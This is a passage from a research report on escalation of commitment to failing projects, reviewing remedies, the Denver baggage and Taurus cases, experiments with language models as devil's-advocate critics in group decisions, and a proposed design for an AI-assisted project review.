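If the people who chose a project cannot judge it, someone else could decide whether to continue it. Staw and Ross recommended replacing managers partway through a project or having different people make the first and later decisions. The replication by Dhanda and colleagues offers some support for this, since participants gave less money to a failing division if they had not chosen it.

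Whether replacing a manager helps may depend on what the successor thinks of the project. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that participants who had made the initial choice favored it more strongly than those who had not, and that this preference explained their persistence. People who had not made the choice but liked it reinvested about as much as those who had. A successor whom the old manager recruited for believing in the project would therefore change very little.

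Personal ties can also carry commitment from one person to another. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) tested the common advice to bring in a second decision maker. According to Medical Xpress' *Don't stand by me* (2009), they concluded that the decision should go to an unrelated outsider rather than an insider with personal connections to the previous leader. However, when Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested directly whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation, their two experiments gave inconsistent results.

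Someone with no attachment may also give up too soon. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes three experiments with a game based on poker, in which participants could win real money. They paid to reveal cards one at a time, with the cost doubling each time, and could quit at any time and keep their remaining points. In some rounds, the computer had made the earlier bets.

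Participants were more likely to keep betting when they had made the earlier bets themselves than when a computer had made them, even if the computer had bet optimally, so better hands alone do not explain the difference. Whether participants had wanted to make the earlier bets also mattered, but unlike in the 2009 experiments, responsibility had a separate effect. People who were not responsible for the earlier bets, or had not wanted to make them, were more likely to abandon hands worth playing.

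Replacing a manager can therefore exchange one error for the other. In the running example, continuing a project loses an expected $10 million if its chance of success is 30% and gains an expected $10 million if the chance is 50%. If a firm has equal numbers of both kinds of project, a committed manager who continues all of them and a detached successor who stops all of them produce the same expected result. The successor does better only if most of the troubled projects should end.

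A firm can keep the same people and change how they reach a decision. Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor (2016), in *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*, compared collaborative groups, which decide jointly, with consultative ones, in which one person decides after hearing the others. The participants were 233 professionals with project management experience. Collaborative groups escalated more than consultative ones when the earlier investment was money, and less when it was time. A troubled project has usually used up both, so this result does not favor either rule.

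### Making failure less threatening

Managers who fear blame have a reason to keep a project alive, so Staw and Ross also recommended telling them that their original decision had been good at the time. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) with 123 employees of an international engineering firm who had managerial experience.

Participants imagined running one of the firm's divisions. The division had authorized $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Half were to assume they had authorized the spending, and half that a predecessor had. The feedback either praised the judgment of whoever was responsible or called the result a possible disaster that showed poor judgment.

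Participants could stop or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. The amounts are those of the running example, in thousands instead of millions, so continuing makes sense only above a 40% chance. At 20%, continuing loses $20,000 on average. Participants also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would continue.

| Who authorized the spending | Feedback on the decision | Chose to continue | Average lowest acceptable chance |
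|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgment | 21 of 31 | 29.1% |
| The participant | Poor judgment | 9 of 29 | 48.6% |
| A predecessor | Good judgment | 11 of 28 | 40.9% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgment | 15 of 30 | 39.6% |

Reassurance backfired with participants who were responsible for the project. About two thirds of those told they had shown good judgment continued, compared with fewer than a third of those told the opposite. The feedback made no clear difference to people who had inherited the project. On average, they set their threshold almost exactly where it should be, but individual thresholds varied widely, and 26 of the 58 still took the bad gamble.

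Dunegan and colleagues found that, among participants responsible for the spending, those who were reassured about their decision also saw less risk in spending more. The praise seems to have improved their opinion of the project, much as flattery made chief executives surer of their strategies. Telling a manager that the original decision was sensible, an approach suggested earlier in this report, may therefore encourage the manager to continue. An adviser who does this would at least have to state the project's current odds of success just as plainly.

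The experiment changed the wording of the options along with the feedback, which makes the cause of the result uncertain. Reassured participants could "save" the remaining $40,000, while criticized ones had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when choices are described as losses, so the wording probably doesn't explain why criticism made responsible participants more cautious. It could still have changed the size of the effect.

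Simonson and Staw (1992) reached the opposite conclusion about threat in *Deescalation Strategies*, which compared several remedies directly. Making bad outcomes less threatening was one of the three most effective, along with setting minimum targets and judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

Dunegan and colleagues suggest keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results to them in negative terms. This would be risky as a general policy because managers who expect blame can delay or soften the reports others depend on. The experiment could not show this problem because everyone in it already knew the facts. *De-Escalating IT Projects*, a guide to rescuing troubled technology projects, instead recommends rewarding people who report bad news. A firm could be blunt about a project's prospects without punishing the person who reports them.

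### Judging the process and setting targets

Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, could not reproduce the effect of process accountability, which means judging managers by how they make a decision, on escalation. Their first experiment followed Simonson and Staw's materials and procedure as closely as possible. Their second used more participants and a stronger form of accountability. Neither process nor outcome accountability made a difference to escalation in either experiment.

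A firm may still want to judge managers this way, but it shouldn't rely on the policy to end failing projects. The failed replication also lowers confidence somewhat in Simonson and Staw's other results, although it did not test them.

Their minimum targets are a kind of stopping rule, which the firm sets before anyone has a failure to explain. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer tested a related approach in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*. They asked groups to make an if-then plan for viewing their project as a neutral observer would. For example, a group might agree that if bad news arrives, its members will consider the project as if a stranger had started it. Escalation was lower only in groups that added such a plan to their general goal of investing well.

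A target helps only if missing it should change the decision. Suppose a firm gives a project a 50% chance of success before a trial. Of projects that eventually succeed, 80% pass a trial like this one, and of those that eventually fail, 30% pass. If the project fails the trial, its chance of success falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

The firm should then stop, because 22% is below the 40% it needs. But if the project had started with a 75% chance, the same failure would lower that chance only to about 46%, and the firm should continue. A rule that ended every project after one failed trial would be wrong in the second case. The firm can do this calculation when it sets the target. It should also decide then who may change the target later, because a target doesn't constrain a manager who can lower it after missing it.

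### What outside consultants can add

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, ran three experiments and found no bias in how people responsible for the initial decision searched for information. This suggests that avoiding facts may not be the main problem, although firms often hire consultants to review a troubled project partly hoping to find facts a committed manager has avoided. If managers already have the facts but interpret them too favorably, an outside judgment may be more useful than another report.

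Consultants can provide that judgment, but apparently only if they know from the start that it is their job. In *The Efficacy of Third-Party Consultation in Preventing Managerial Escalation of Commitment*, Kadous and Sedor (2004) report two experiments in which consultants read about a project that was doing poorly and made recommendations. The results suggest that consultants were unlikely to give good advice on whether to continue the project unless they first read the figures with that question in mind.

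Kadous and Sedor attribute this to how people organize what they read. A consultant hired to improve a project's cost reporting, for example, would look for gaps in the reports and remember the figures in those terms. If the client later asks whether the project should continue, the consultant may have read every relevant number but never compared the remaining costs with the likely payoff. Working harder at that point probably would not help much.

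To apply the remedy, a firm only has to put the question in the consultant's brief before sending the documents. This may also avoid the problem Loh and colleagues found, that internal consultants became less inclined to disagree after being asked to voice their concerns. Consultants who are asked for a recommendation either way are not being asked to oppose a colleague. However, Kadous and Sedor studied the consultants' advice, not whether managers followed it.

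### How Denver gave up its baggage system

Denver's airport project shows how consultants' advice can influence decisions at one stage and fail to do so at another. The city planned to open a new airport in October 1993. *Denver International Airport* (1995), a chronology by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, records that in August 1990 the consulting firm Breier Neidle Patrone Associates compared five ways of moving baggage. The firm doubted that a single automated system for the whole airport could be ready in time. The city took this advice and chose ordinary carts pulled by small tractors.

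In July 1991, the city reversed its decision. Its aviation director wanted one system for the entire airport, and baggage experts at United and American Airlines assured him it could be finished on schedule. In November, a committee of airlines pointed out that, under the project's own schedule, the system would not be finished until mid-1994. Several airlines then urged the city to wait. The city still signed a $195.6 million contract with BAE Automated Systems in May 1992.

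The consultants' warning had a clear basis, and the city had acted on it once, but nothing prevented a later decision maker from finding experts who disagreed. Montealegre (1996), in *What Can We Learn from the Implementation of the Automated Baggage-Handling System*, adds that the consultants who wrote the new system's specification were not responsible for monitoring its construction. Management apparently did not understand the scale of the problem until it had to postpone the opening.

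*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the city's eventual retreat into four phases: recognizing the problem, reexamining the existing plan, looking for an alternative and carrying out an exit.

Denver was slow to recognize that its airport baggage system was in trouble. City engineers warned repeatedly in 1993 that the contractor, BAE, would miss its deadlines, and the city postponed the airport's opening twice that year. The first large test, in February 1994, produced major failures. The city later invited reporters to another test, where they saw clothes and other belongings lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb then postponed the opening indefinitely, but at first he said the airport would not open until the baggage system worked.

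**Reexamination** began in May 1994, when the city hired another consulting firm, Logplan, both to assess the automated system and to find alternatives that would let the airport open as soon as possible. This was close to the kind of assignment that Kadous and Sedor recommend. If the city had asked only how to repair the system, Logplan might have produced a repair plan.

Logplan recommended building a conventional baggage system, the alternative the city had chosen in 1990, to use until the automated one was ready. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) put the airport system's deficit at $18 million to $19 million a month and the cost of the conventional baggage system at about $51 million. The conventional system would pay for itself if it let the airport open three months sooner. Even at a later estimate of $63 million, it needed to save only about three and a half months.

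That comparison did not depend on what the city had already paid BAE or on whether the automated system would eventually work. Webb could still believe in the system and see that waiting was too expensive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, also by Keil and Montealegre, argues that the city probably would not have considered a short-term alternative without such a visible cost of delay.

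Officials were able to change course without admitting a mistake by blaming BAE and calling the conventional system a temporary measure and a future backup. But Webb had not prepared United, which objected to losing automation in its concourse. In September 1994, the city, United and BAE negotiated a compromise in which the city would pay about $35 million to modify the automated system. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, with automation only for United's outbound and odd-sized bags.

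This greatly reduced the commitment but did not end it. According to Calleam Consulting's *Case Study* (2008), the remaining system never worked well, and United abandoned it in 2005, when maintenance cost $1 million a month. Presenting the retreat as temporary made it easier in 1994, but may have helped keep the automated system in use for another decade.

### A new chief executive who did not stop

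The MIT Sloan Management Review article applies the same four phases to Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's attempt to replace paper share settlement with a computer system. Peter Rawlins inherited the project when he became chief executive in November 1989. He seems to be the kind of replacement Staw and Ross had in mind, since he had not chosen the project and later said he had doubted it from the start, but he left it alone for about three years. Colleagues told him that Taurus was in good hands, and he concentrated on reorganizing the exchange.

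The choice of consultant also mattered. Coopers & Lybrand, which had a partner overseeing Taurus full time, reviewed the project in August 1991 and judged it feasible, though late. In late 1992, Rawlins commissioned a review from another firm, Andersen Consulting. Andersen reported that the design was still incomplete and that finishing and testing the system would take three more years.

Rawlins decided to end the project but expected the board to trust Coopers over him, so he hired a senior Coopers partner to investigate too. The partner's report largely agreed with Andersen's. Rawlins also showed that the exchange could manage with its existing system while it built a simpler one. The board canceled Taurus in March 1993, after the exchange had spent more than £80 million and financial firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

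Much of this account comes from Rawlins, who had reason to present himself as an early skeptic. The four phases are broad enough to fit almost any project that someone eventually stops, so their fit with Taurus is weak evidence for them. Neither case shows how often similar reviews change nothing.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies from strongest to weakest evidence. The order of the first three is a matter of judgment, because they have different kinds of support.

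| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the decision to someone with no preference for the project | Who decides | Several experiments, some with real money, in which people favored their own or preferred choices | Mixed results when researchers tested a change of decision maker; newcomers may stop too early |
| Set a minimum target in advance | Information: which results count as failure | One direct comparison of remedies, and a related result for if-then plans | A badly chosen target can end a good project |
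| Ask an outside reviewer whether to continue or stop | Information | Two experiments on consultants' advice, and the Denver and Taurus cases | Managers may ignore the advice or find another expert |
| Add a devil's advocate to a divided group | Information, and who decides if the firm adds a doubter | One experiment on escalation | Little reason to expect the same in a group that agrees |
| Make failure less threatening | Incentives | One experiment in favor | Reassurance increased escalation in another experiment |
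| Have the group decide jointly | Who decides | Less escalation over time in one experiment | More escalation over money in the same experiment |
| Judge managers by their process | Incentives | One experiment in favor | Two later experiments found no effect |

The remedies that change incentives rank low, but this may partly reflect how researchers test them. In an experiment, researchers can tell participants that someone will evaluate them, but they cannot put participants' careers at risk. Managers' jobs really were at stake in the London Stock Exchange's Taurus project. Rawlins believed that the board would not cancel the project if its members had to take the blame, so he offered to take the blame himself and resigned on the day the exchange announced the cancellation. Making that offer was easier for him than it would be for most managers, since by his own account he had already planned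 to leave that year.

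## AI systems as assigned critics in experiments

Most people who argue against a colleague's project risk more than Rawlins did. A language model has no promotion or friendship to lose, so it could play devil's advocate at every meeting.

Since 2024, researchers have tested AI systems as assigned critics in groups that discuss a decision by text. None of these experiments measured escalation after losses. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or chose a job candidate, a contractor or a host city, and nobody had an earlier investment to defend. The results are still useful because a critic can't stop a failing project if people ignore it or if its objections don't improve their judgment.

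### Criticizing people and criticizing another AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with 350 participants in 120 groups, which started with three members each. For each of eight criminal defendants, participants read a profile and individually predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on incomplete data, which made it unreliable for Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses.

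The critic ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. It had four versions, each of which challenged either the prediction most of the group had made or the one from RiskComp, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. The interactive critic checked whether a participant's message analyzed the case and, if so, whether the analysis supported the position it was challenging. If it did, the critic challenged the participant's reasoning in a sentence or two.

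Only the interactive critic of RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points at most (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons, one for each critic. If the comparisons were independent and no critic had any effect, at least one would produce a p-value this low about 18% of the time.

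The gain also came mainly from defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data. No version of the critic significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong.

The AI critics that challenged the majority's opinion had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critics' arguments were unconvincing, or that having their views challenged made people less confident and less willing to talk. Only 17 groups had the interactive version, so the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

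People may find it easier to reconsider a machine's opinion than their own. If so, a firm could use a second model to argue against an AI adviser's recommendation to continue a project. But participants had no reason to want RiskComp to be right, whereas a manager may badly want to keep a favorable recommendation.

Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition did. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 in groups with no critic. The critic challenged whoever agreed with RiskComp, so participants may have thought less of their teammates after seeing it criticize their arguments.

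Some groups stopped listening. When the critic kept repeating itself, one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

### A critic among three seniors and a junior

A person who disagrees with more powerful colleagues might find it easier to speak up if a machine objected too. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 Korean participants in 12 groups of four. In each group, three randomly chosen members were "seniors" and the fourth was a "junior". The seniors' instructions emphasized stability, while the junior's encouraged an ambitious choice. The seniors would also decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

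Each group held two 20-minute discussions, one about promoting an employee and one about choosing a contractor. A critic based on GPT-4o joined one of the discussions. About every eight messages, it summarized the emerging majority opinion, acknowledged the reasons for it and gently questioned it. Another part of the system checked that the critic was not repeating itself.

The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without being punished or excluded.

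| Rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, AI critic | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. The changes in psychological safety and workload could easily be due to chance.

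In interviews, one junior participant said the critic had made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same. A senior participant found the critic useful at first but increasingly ignored it as the discussion went on.

### Speaking on a junior's behalf

An AI critic that generates its own objections may never raise the one a junior member is afraid to mention. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the junior member send the AI a private message, which the AI rewords and posts as its own opinion. An ordinary anonymous message would reveal that someone in the group disagreed, and in a small group the others might guess who. The paper describes the system but does not test it.

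Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 96 participants in 24 groups and the same roles and similar tasks. Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with an AI critic. In half of the groups, the critic made only its own arguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages, which the seniors did not know about.

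The table shows the estimated change in juniors' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with having no AI.

| Juniors' rating | Critic only | Critic that also relayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 (not significant) | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalized | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Influence on the group | +0.43 (not significant) | −1.24 |
| Overall experience of the process | +0.89 | −1.08 |
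| Satisfaction with the outcome | +1.17 | −0.63 |

Relaying juniors' opinions through an AI was meant to protect the juniors, but it left them feeling less safe, less influential and more marginalized. Several seniors admitted ignoring the AI, one because its words carried less weight than a person's. Being ignored did the junior little harm when the AI was making its own arguments. But when the AI relayed the junior's opinion, the junior watched the seniors ignore it and could not claim the opinion without giving up the protection.

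The design also made the relay awkward to use. Juniors had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, and by then the discussion might have moved on. One junior said the AI had worded the idea too formally. Juniors with the relay did not send more messages. They typed more text, but this increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

These results rest on only 12 juniors in each AI condition. The critic-only results also probably don't confirm the 2025 experiment independently, because the later paper seems to include the 12 groups from that experiment. In both papers, juniors who had the critic reported psychological safety with exactly the same average and spread, and some interview quotations are nearly identical.

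Neither paper measured whether groups made better decisions. In the 2026 experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred, and most still did when the critic took part. In the 2025 experiment, the seniors became more satisfied with the outcome when a critic was present. A project board could likewise feel that it had considered the objections, and so be more comfortable continuing as before.

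### A facilitator that helped groups choose correctly

The strongest evidence for better decisions comes from a hiring task. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. Each participant saw some ratings that the whole group had and some that nobody else had, so the group had to share information to identify the best candidate.

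One GPT-5 model read the discussion as it developed and scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to send a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a devil's advocate argument. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message in fewer than 75 words.

The score for devil's advocacy rose when all three members agreed quickly without considering alternatives, and fell when they were already arguing. The critic then named the group's favorite candidate, chose a rival and gave strong reasons to prefer the rival. The researchers did not tell the critic the candidates' ratings, so it had to build its case from what participants had written.

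A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, the AI messaged each participant privately, and in the rest, it messaged the whole group. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each AI condition. The difference between groups with and without AI was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The experiment cannot show how much of this gain came from the critic, because it did not test the AI's summaries and criticism separately. Nearly every participant in the AI conditions saw a summary, while 56% of those who received private messages and 76% of those in groups with a shared AI saw a devil's advocate argument.

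The AI may have helped groups agree as well as judge the candidates. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high in groups with private messages as in groups without AI.

Suppose that 60% of the groups without AI voted unanimously. An odds ratio of 4.11 would raise that to about 86%. If unanimous groups were right equally often with and without AI, the share of correct groups would rise from 32.6% to about 47%, which is more than half of the observed gain. Making agreement easier would help in a hiring task where groups that disagree earn no bonus, but it could do harm on a project board that wrongly favors continuing.

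The AI also seems to have changed what people discussed. Groups with a shared AI revealed an average of 2.3 privately held ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, which was not significantly more, although they chose correctly just as often. They did spend less of their discussion repeating information everyone already had.

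The shared AI's instructions listed the topics on which each member held private information, such as teaching or funding, so it could ask the right person about each topic. An AI assistant in a company might lack this advantage. In a project meeting, for example, its instructions may not mention that an engineer has seen the results of a failed trial.

### Why sharing more information may not be enough

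An earlier and larger experiment found no improvement in decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. GPT-4o facilitated 70 of the groups. It had to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and keep track of the arguments for and against each city, but it did not have to challenge anyone.

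Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help, and more of them had every member contribute something new (61% compared with 39%). But only 23% of groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups with no help and 30% of groups with human facilitators. None of these differences was statistically significant.

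By a rough calculation from these percentages, the AI facilitator's effect was between a 23-point fall and a 6-point rise. A 24-point gain like the one in the hiring task therefore seems unlikely in this task.

Most groups had enough information to do better. Of the groups with the AI facilitator, 63% would have chosen the best city if they had counted the positive and negative facts they mentioned. Their choices were more closely associated with what they said about the city they had been led to prefer than with what they said about the best one. In a troubled project, an AI could similarly bring all the relevant facts to the board's attention without changing how the board weighs them.

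The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Choosing a city | Choosing a job candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What the AI did | Encouraged sharing and tracked arguments | Summarized, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate |
| When it spoke | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
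| Members' information before discussion | Favored the same wrong city | Each favored a different candidate |
| Correct choices without AI | 31% | 32.6% |
| Correct choices with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The criticism may explain the different results, but so may the newer model, its better timing, or members' starting preferences. In the city task, every participant had information that favored the same wrong answer, so nobody had an obvious reason to object. In the hiring task, members' information favored three different candidates, and one member had reason to favor the right one from the start.

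This explanation would fit the earlier findings on human groups, including Greitemeyer and colleagues' result that a devil's advocate reduced escalation in groups that were already divided.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, reports a similar pattern with a chatbot that was not a critic. The study had 1,173 participants in 391 groups. Some groups first reflected on the issue with a chatbot that did not push them toward any view. Their later discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a measure of quality than those of groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of groups that had reflected without AI. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed. These gains were in the quality of discussion, which does not guarantee a good decision.

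If AI help depends on existing disagreement, an AI critic would, like a human devil's advocate, do least for a board whose members all want to continue. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same AI critic to some groups that agree and others that don't.

### Whether a machine avoids the social cost

Human groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry often made better decisions but were less satisfied and less willing to work together again. Using an AI critic removes one source of these problems, because no member has to take an unpopular role. The role may also be easier for an AI than for a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people asked to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for something they did not believe and produced superficial objections.

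The experiments had mixed results on whether the other drawbacks remain. Satisfaction rose in the groups of seniors and juniors, and Córdova and colleagues found no difference in mutual respect, discussion flow or mental workload between groups with and without AI. But in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the critic that improved accuracy also lowered people's opinion of their teammates' contributions.

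Differences in how the critics spoke could explain some of this. In the groups with a hierarchy, the critic spoke only occasionally and began by acknowledging the majority's reasons. The RiskComp critic answered individual participants and told them why they might be wrong. It also led to the longest discussions, about 200 words longer than those in groups with no critic.

But people may also find an AI critic pleasant because it changes so little. The seniors usually got the decision they wanted, so its objections took only a few minutes of their time. They might have liked it less if it had persuaded the group to reject their choice. A firm that chose a critic by how comfortable people were with it could therefore end up with one that nobody took seriously.

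### Why a machine is easy to dismiss

Nemeth objected to human devil's advocates because people discount an argument from someone who is only playing a role. People can also dismiss an AI critic's argument because it comes from an AI. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues told all participants which messages came from the AI, and several said they might have paid more attention if the same messages had seemed to come from a person. The researchers did not test this, and a company could hardly solve the problem by deceiving its staff about the source.

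Some seniors also noticed that the AI argued against whatever the group currently believed, so its position changed when the group's did. Its objections are therefore weak evidence about the decision, like those of a human critic who has to object to every project.

Choosing the moment more carefully does not solve this problem. Suppose that a critic speaks only when a board agrees quickly, and that boards agree quickly on 70% of projects that will succeed and 40% of those that will fail. For a project with a 50% chance of success, the critic's appearance would raise that chance to:

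(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 64%

The interruption would then be a mildly encouraging sign, even though it is meant to make the board doubt the project. Members would have to read the critic's arguments and then judge them on their merits.

### Adding arguments or protecting dissenters

An AI critic could improve a decision by raising arguments nobody else has thought of, or by making it easier for people to voice doubts they already have. There is little evidence that the added arguments help. The critic of RiskComp raised considerations that participants might have missed and sometimes corrected their mistakes about a case, but its effect on accuracy was small and uncertain. In the hiring task, the AI did not have the ratings, so any new facts had to come from the participants.

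The evidence that an AI critic protects dissenters is also mixed. The critic seems to have made disagreement more comfortable but not more influential. The junior who felt less alone got the kind of relief a lone dissenter might get from an ally. On average, though, juniors did not feel significantly safer or more influential with the critic, and they did not send more messages.

Lee and colleagues did not compare the AI with a second human junior because they thought adding one would change the hierarchy they wanted to study. That comparison would help a firm decide whether to buy an AI critic or invite another skeptical employee. A human ally can answer the seniors from experience and take responsibility for the objection, but also needs protection from the seniors.

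### From one choice to a losing project

These experiments did not include groups that had already lost money together, which might benefit most from a critic. Participants were mostly strangers who met once and made decisions that would not affect them later. A manager who defended a project at the last three board meetings has much more reason to reject a critic's arguments than someone choosing a fictional city in an experiment.

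Two experiments described earlier come closer to studying escalation, but neither tested an AI critic in a human group. BIT found that direct advice from a chatbot weakened a sunk-cost effect, but each participant decided alone about an imaginary hotel booking. Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment task to language models rather than people.

The type of task also matters. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out that earlier work on AI critics concentrated on decisions with verifiable answers. A single fact can settle an argument about such a decision. Arguments about a troubled project can rarely be settled that way, and its supporters can explain away almost any objection by predicting that the next trial will go better. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their AI might not help when a decision has no correct answer.

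A direct test could repeat Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment with a language model as the devil's advocate. Some groups would start out divided and others in agreement. Each would make a series of investments in a losing option, and the researchers would record how much it continued to invest. The series would also show whether people keep listening to the AI, which matters because a failing project can last for years and at least one senior was ignoring the AI by the end of a 20-minute discussion.

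## How an assistant could be built to challenge a failing project

Experiments with AI critics have used groups that had no losses to defend, so any design for a real project involves some guesswork. A firm can still give a reason for each design choice and test most of them on its own past projects before relying on the assistant.

### A review of the example project

In the running example, the firm still has to spend $40 million for a possible payoff of $100 million. Suppose a trial before the final stage goes badly. A review could have five steps.

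| Step | In the example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, the team records the chance of success it needs to continue | 40%, because $40m is 40% of $100m | Lowering the standard after bad news |
| One model estimates the chance of success without seeing past spending or the sponsor's view | 30% | Agreement with the sponsor |
| A second model argues against continuing | Two of the three customers who asked for the product have since bought a rival's | Facts missing from the sponsor's account |
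| The manager answers each objection in writing | The trial used an old prototype, and a new trial would cost $5m | Ignoring the criticism, or accepting it without thinking |
| Someone who did not approve the project reads the record and decides | Pays for the trial and withholds the other $35m | Managers judging their own projects |

The team should record both the threshold and the calculation behind it, because the threshold has to rise if the remaining cost rises.

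At 30%, the firm should not spend the full $40 million. The manager's request for a $5 million trial is harder to judge. A trial that settled for certain whether the product works would be worth $14.5 million, as calculated earlier. But suppose that 80% of products that will succeed pass such a trial, and so do 30% of those that will fail. The chance of a pass is then:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

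A pass would raise the chance of success to about 53%, and the firm would spend the other $35 million. A second failure would lower it to about 11%, and the firm would stop. In millions of dollars, the trial is worth:

0.24 × 100 − 0.45 × 35 − 5 = 3.25

The trial is still worth running, but only just. The person who approves it should record that a second failure ends the project. Otherwise the manager could keep the project going by making one small request after another.

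### What the first model should see

The review withholds the sponsor's view from the model so that the model can't lean toward it. The sponsor shouldn't write the project summary either, because a favorable description can reveal the same view. Someone in finance could assemble the file from test reports, budgets and customers' letters. The model should be asked from the start whether the project should continue, as with Kadous and Sedor's consultants.

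Withholding too much information from the assistant causes other errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' work, describes a judge that flagged a faulty answer only when it was also given three relevant passages. In a project review, the file given to the assistant has to include any cancellation penalty or failed safety test.

The history of overruns matters to the decision, though the $60 million already spent does not. If earlier stages cost 25% more than planned, the remaining $40 million of work may well cost $50 million. The file can state that percentage and leave out the total spent. If the firm can't separate the two, it should show the assistant both, since recent models have seldom changed their final choice because of sunk costs.

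The first model should also give its estimate before it receives the case for continuing. This order alone protects very little, because models in the pricing experiment described earlier changed their recommendations more when a suggestion came after their first answer than when it came with the question. The firm therefore has to save the first estimate where the manager can't edit it, and show any later estimate beside it with the reason for the change.

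### Whether a second model is independent

The simplest way to build a critic is to open a new conversation with the same model and tell it to object to the project. This leaves out the manager's earlier messages, but the model still has any blind spots it acquired in training.

Choosing another company's model removes only some of the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If two strong models both predict that a project will succeed, they may be making the same mistake.

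In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a second model improves reviews, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

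Working alone, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65. These figures are rough because they come from the first of three runs, which was Claude's best, and an automatic matching program did the scoring.

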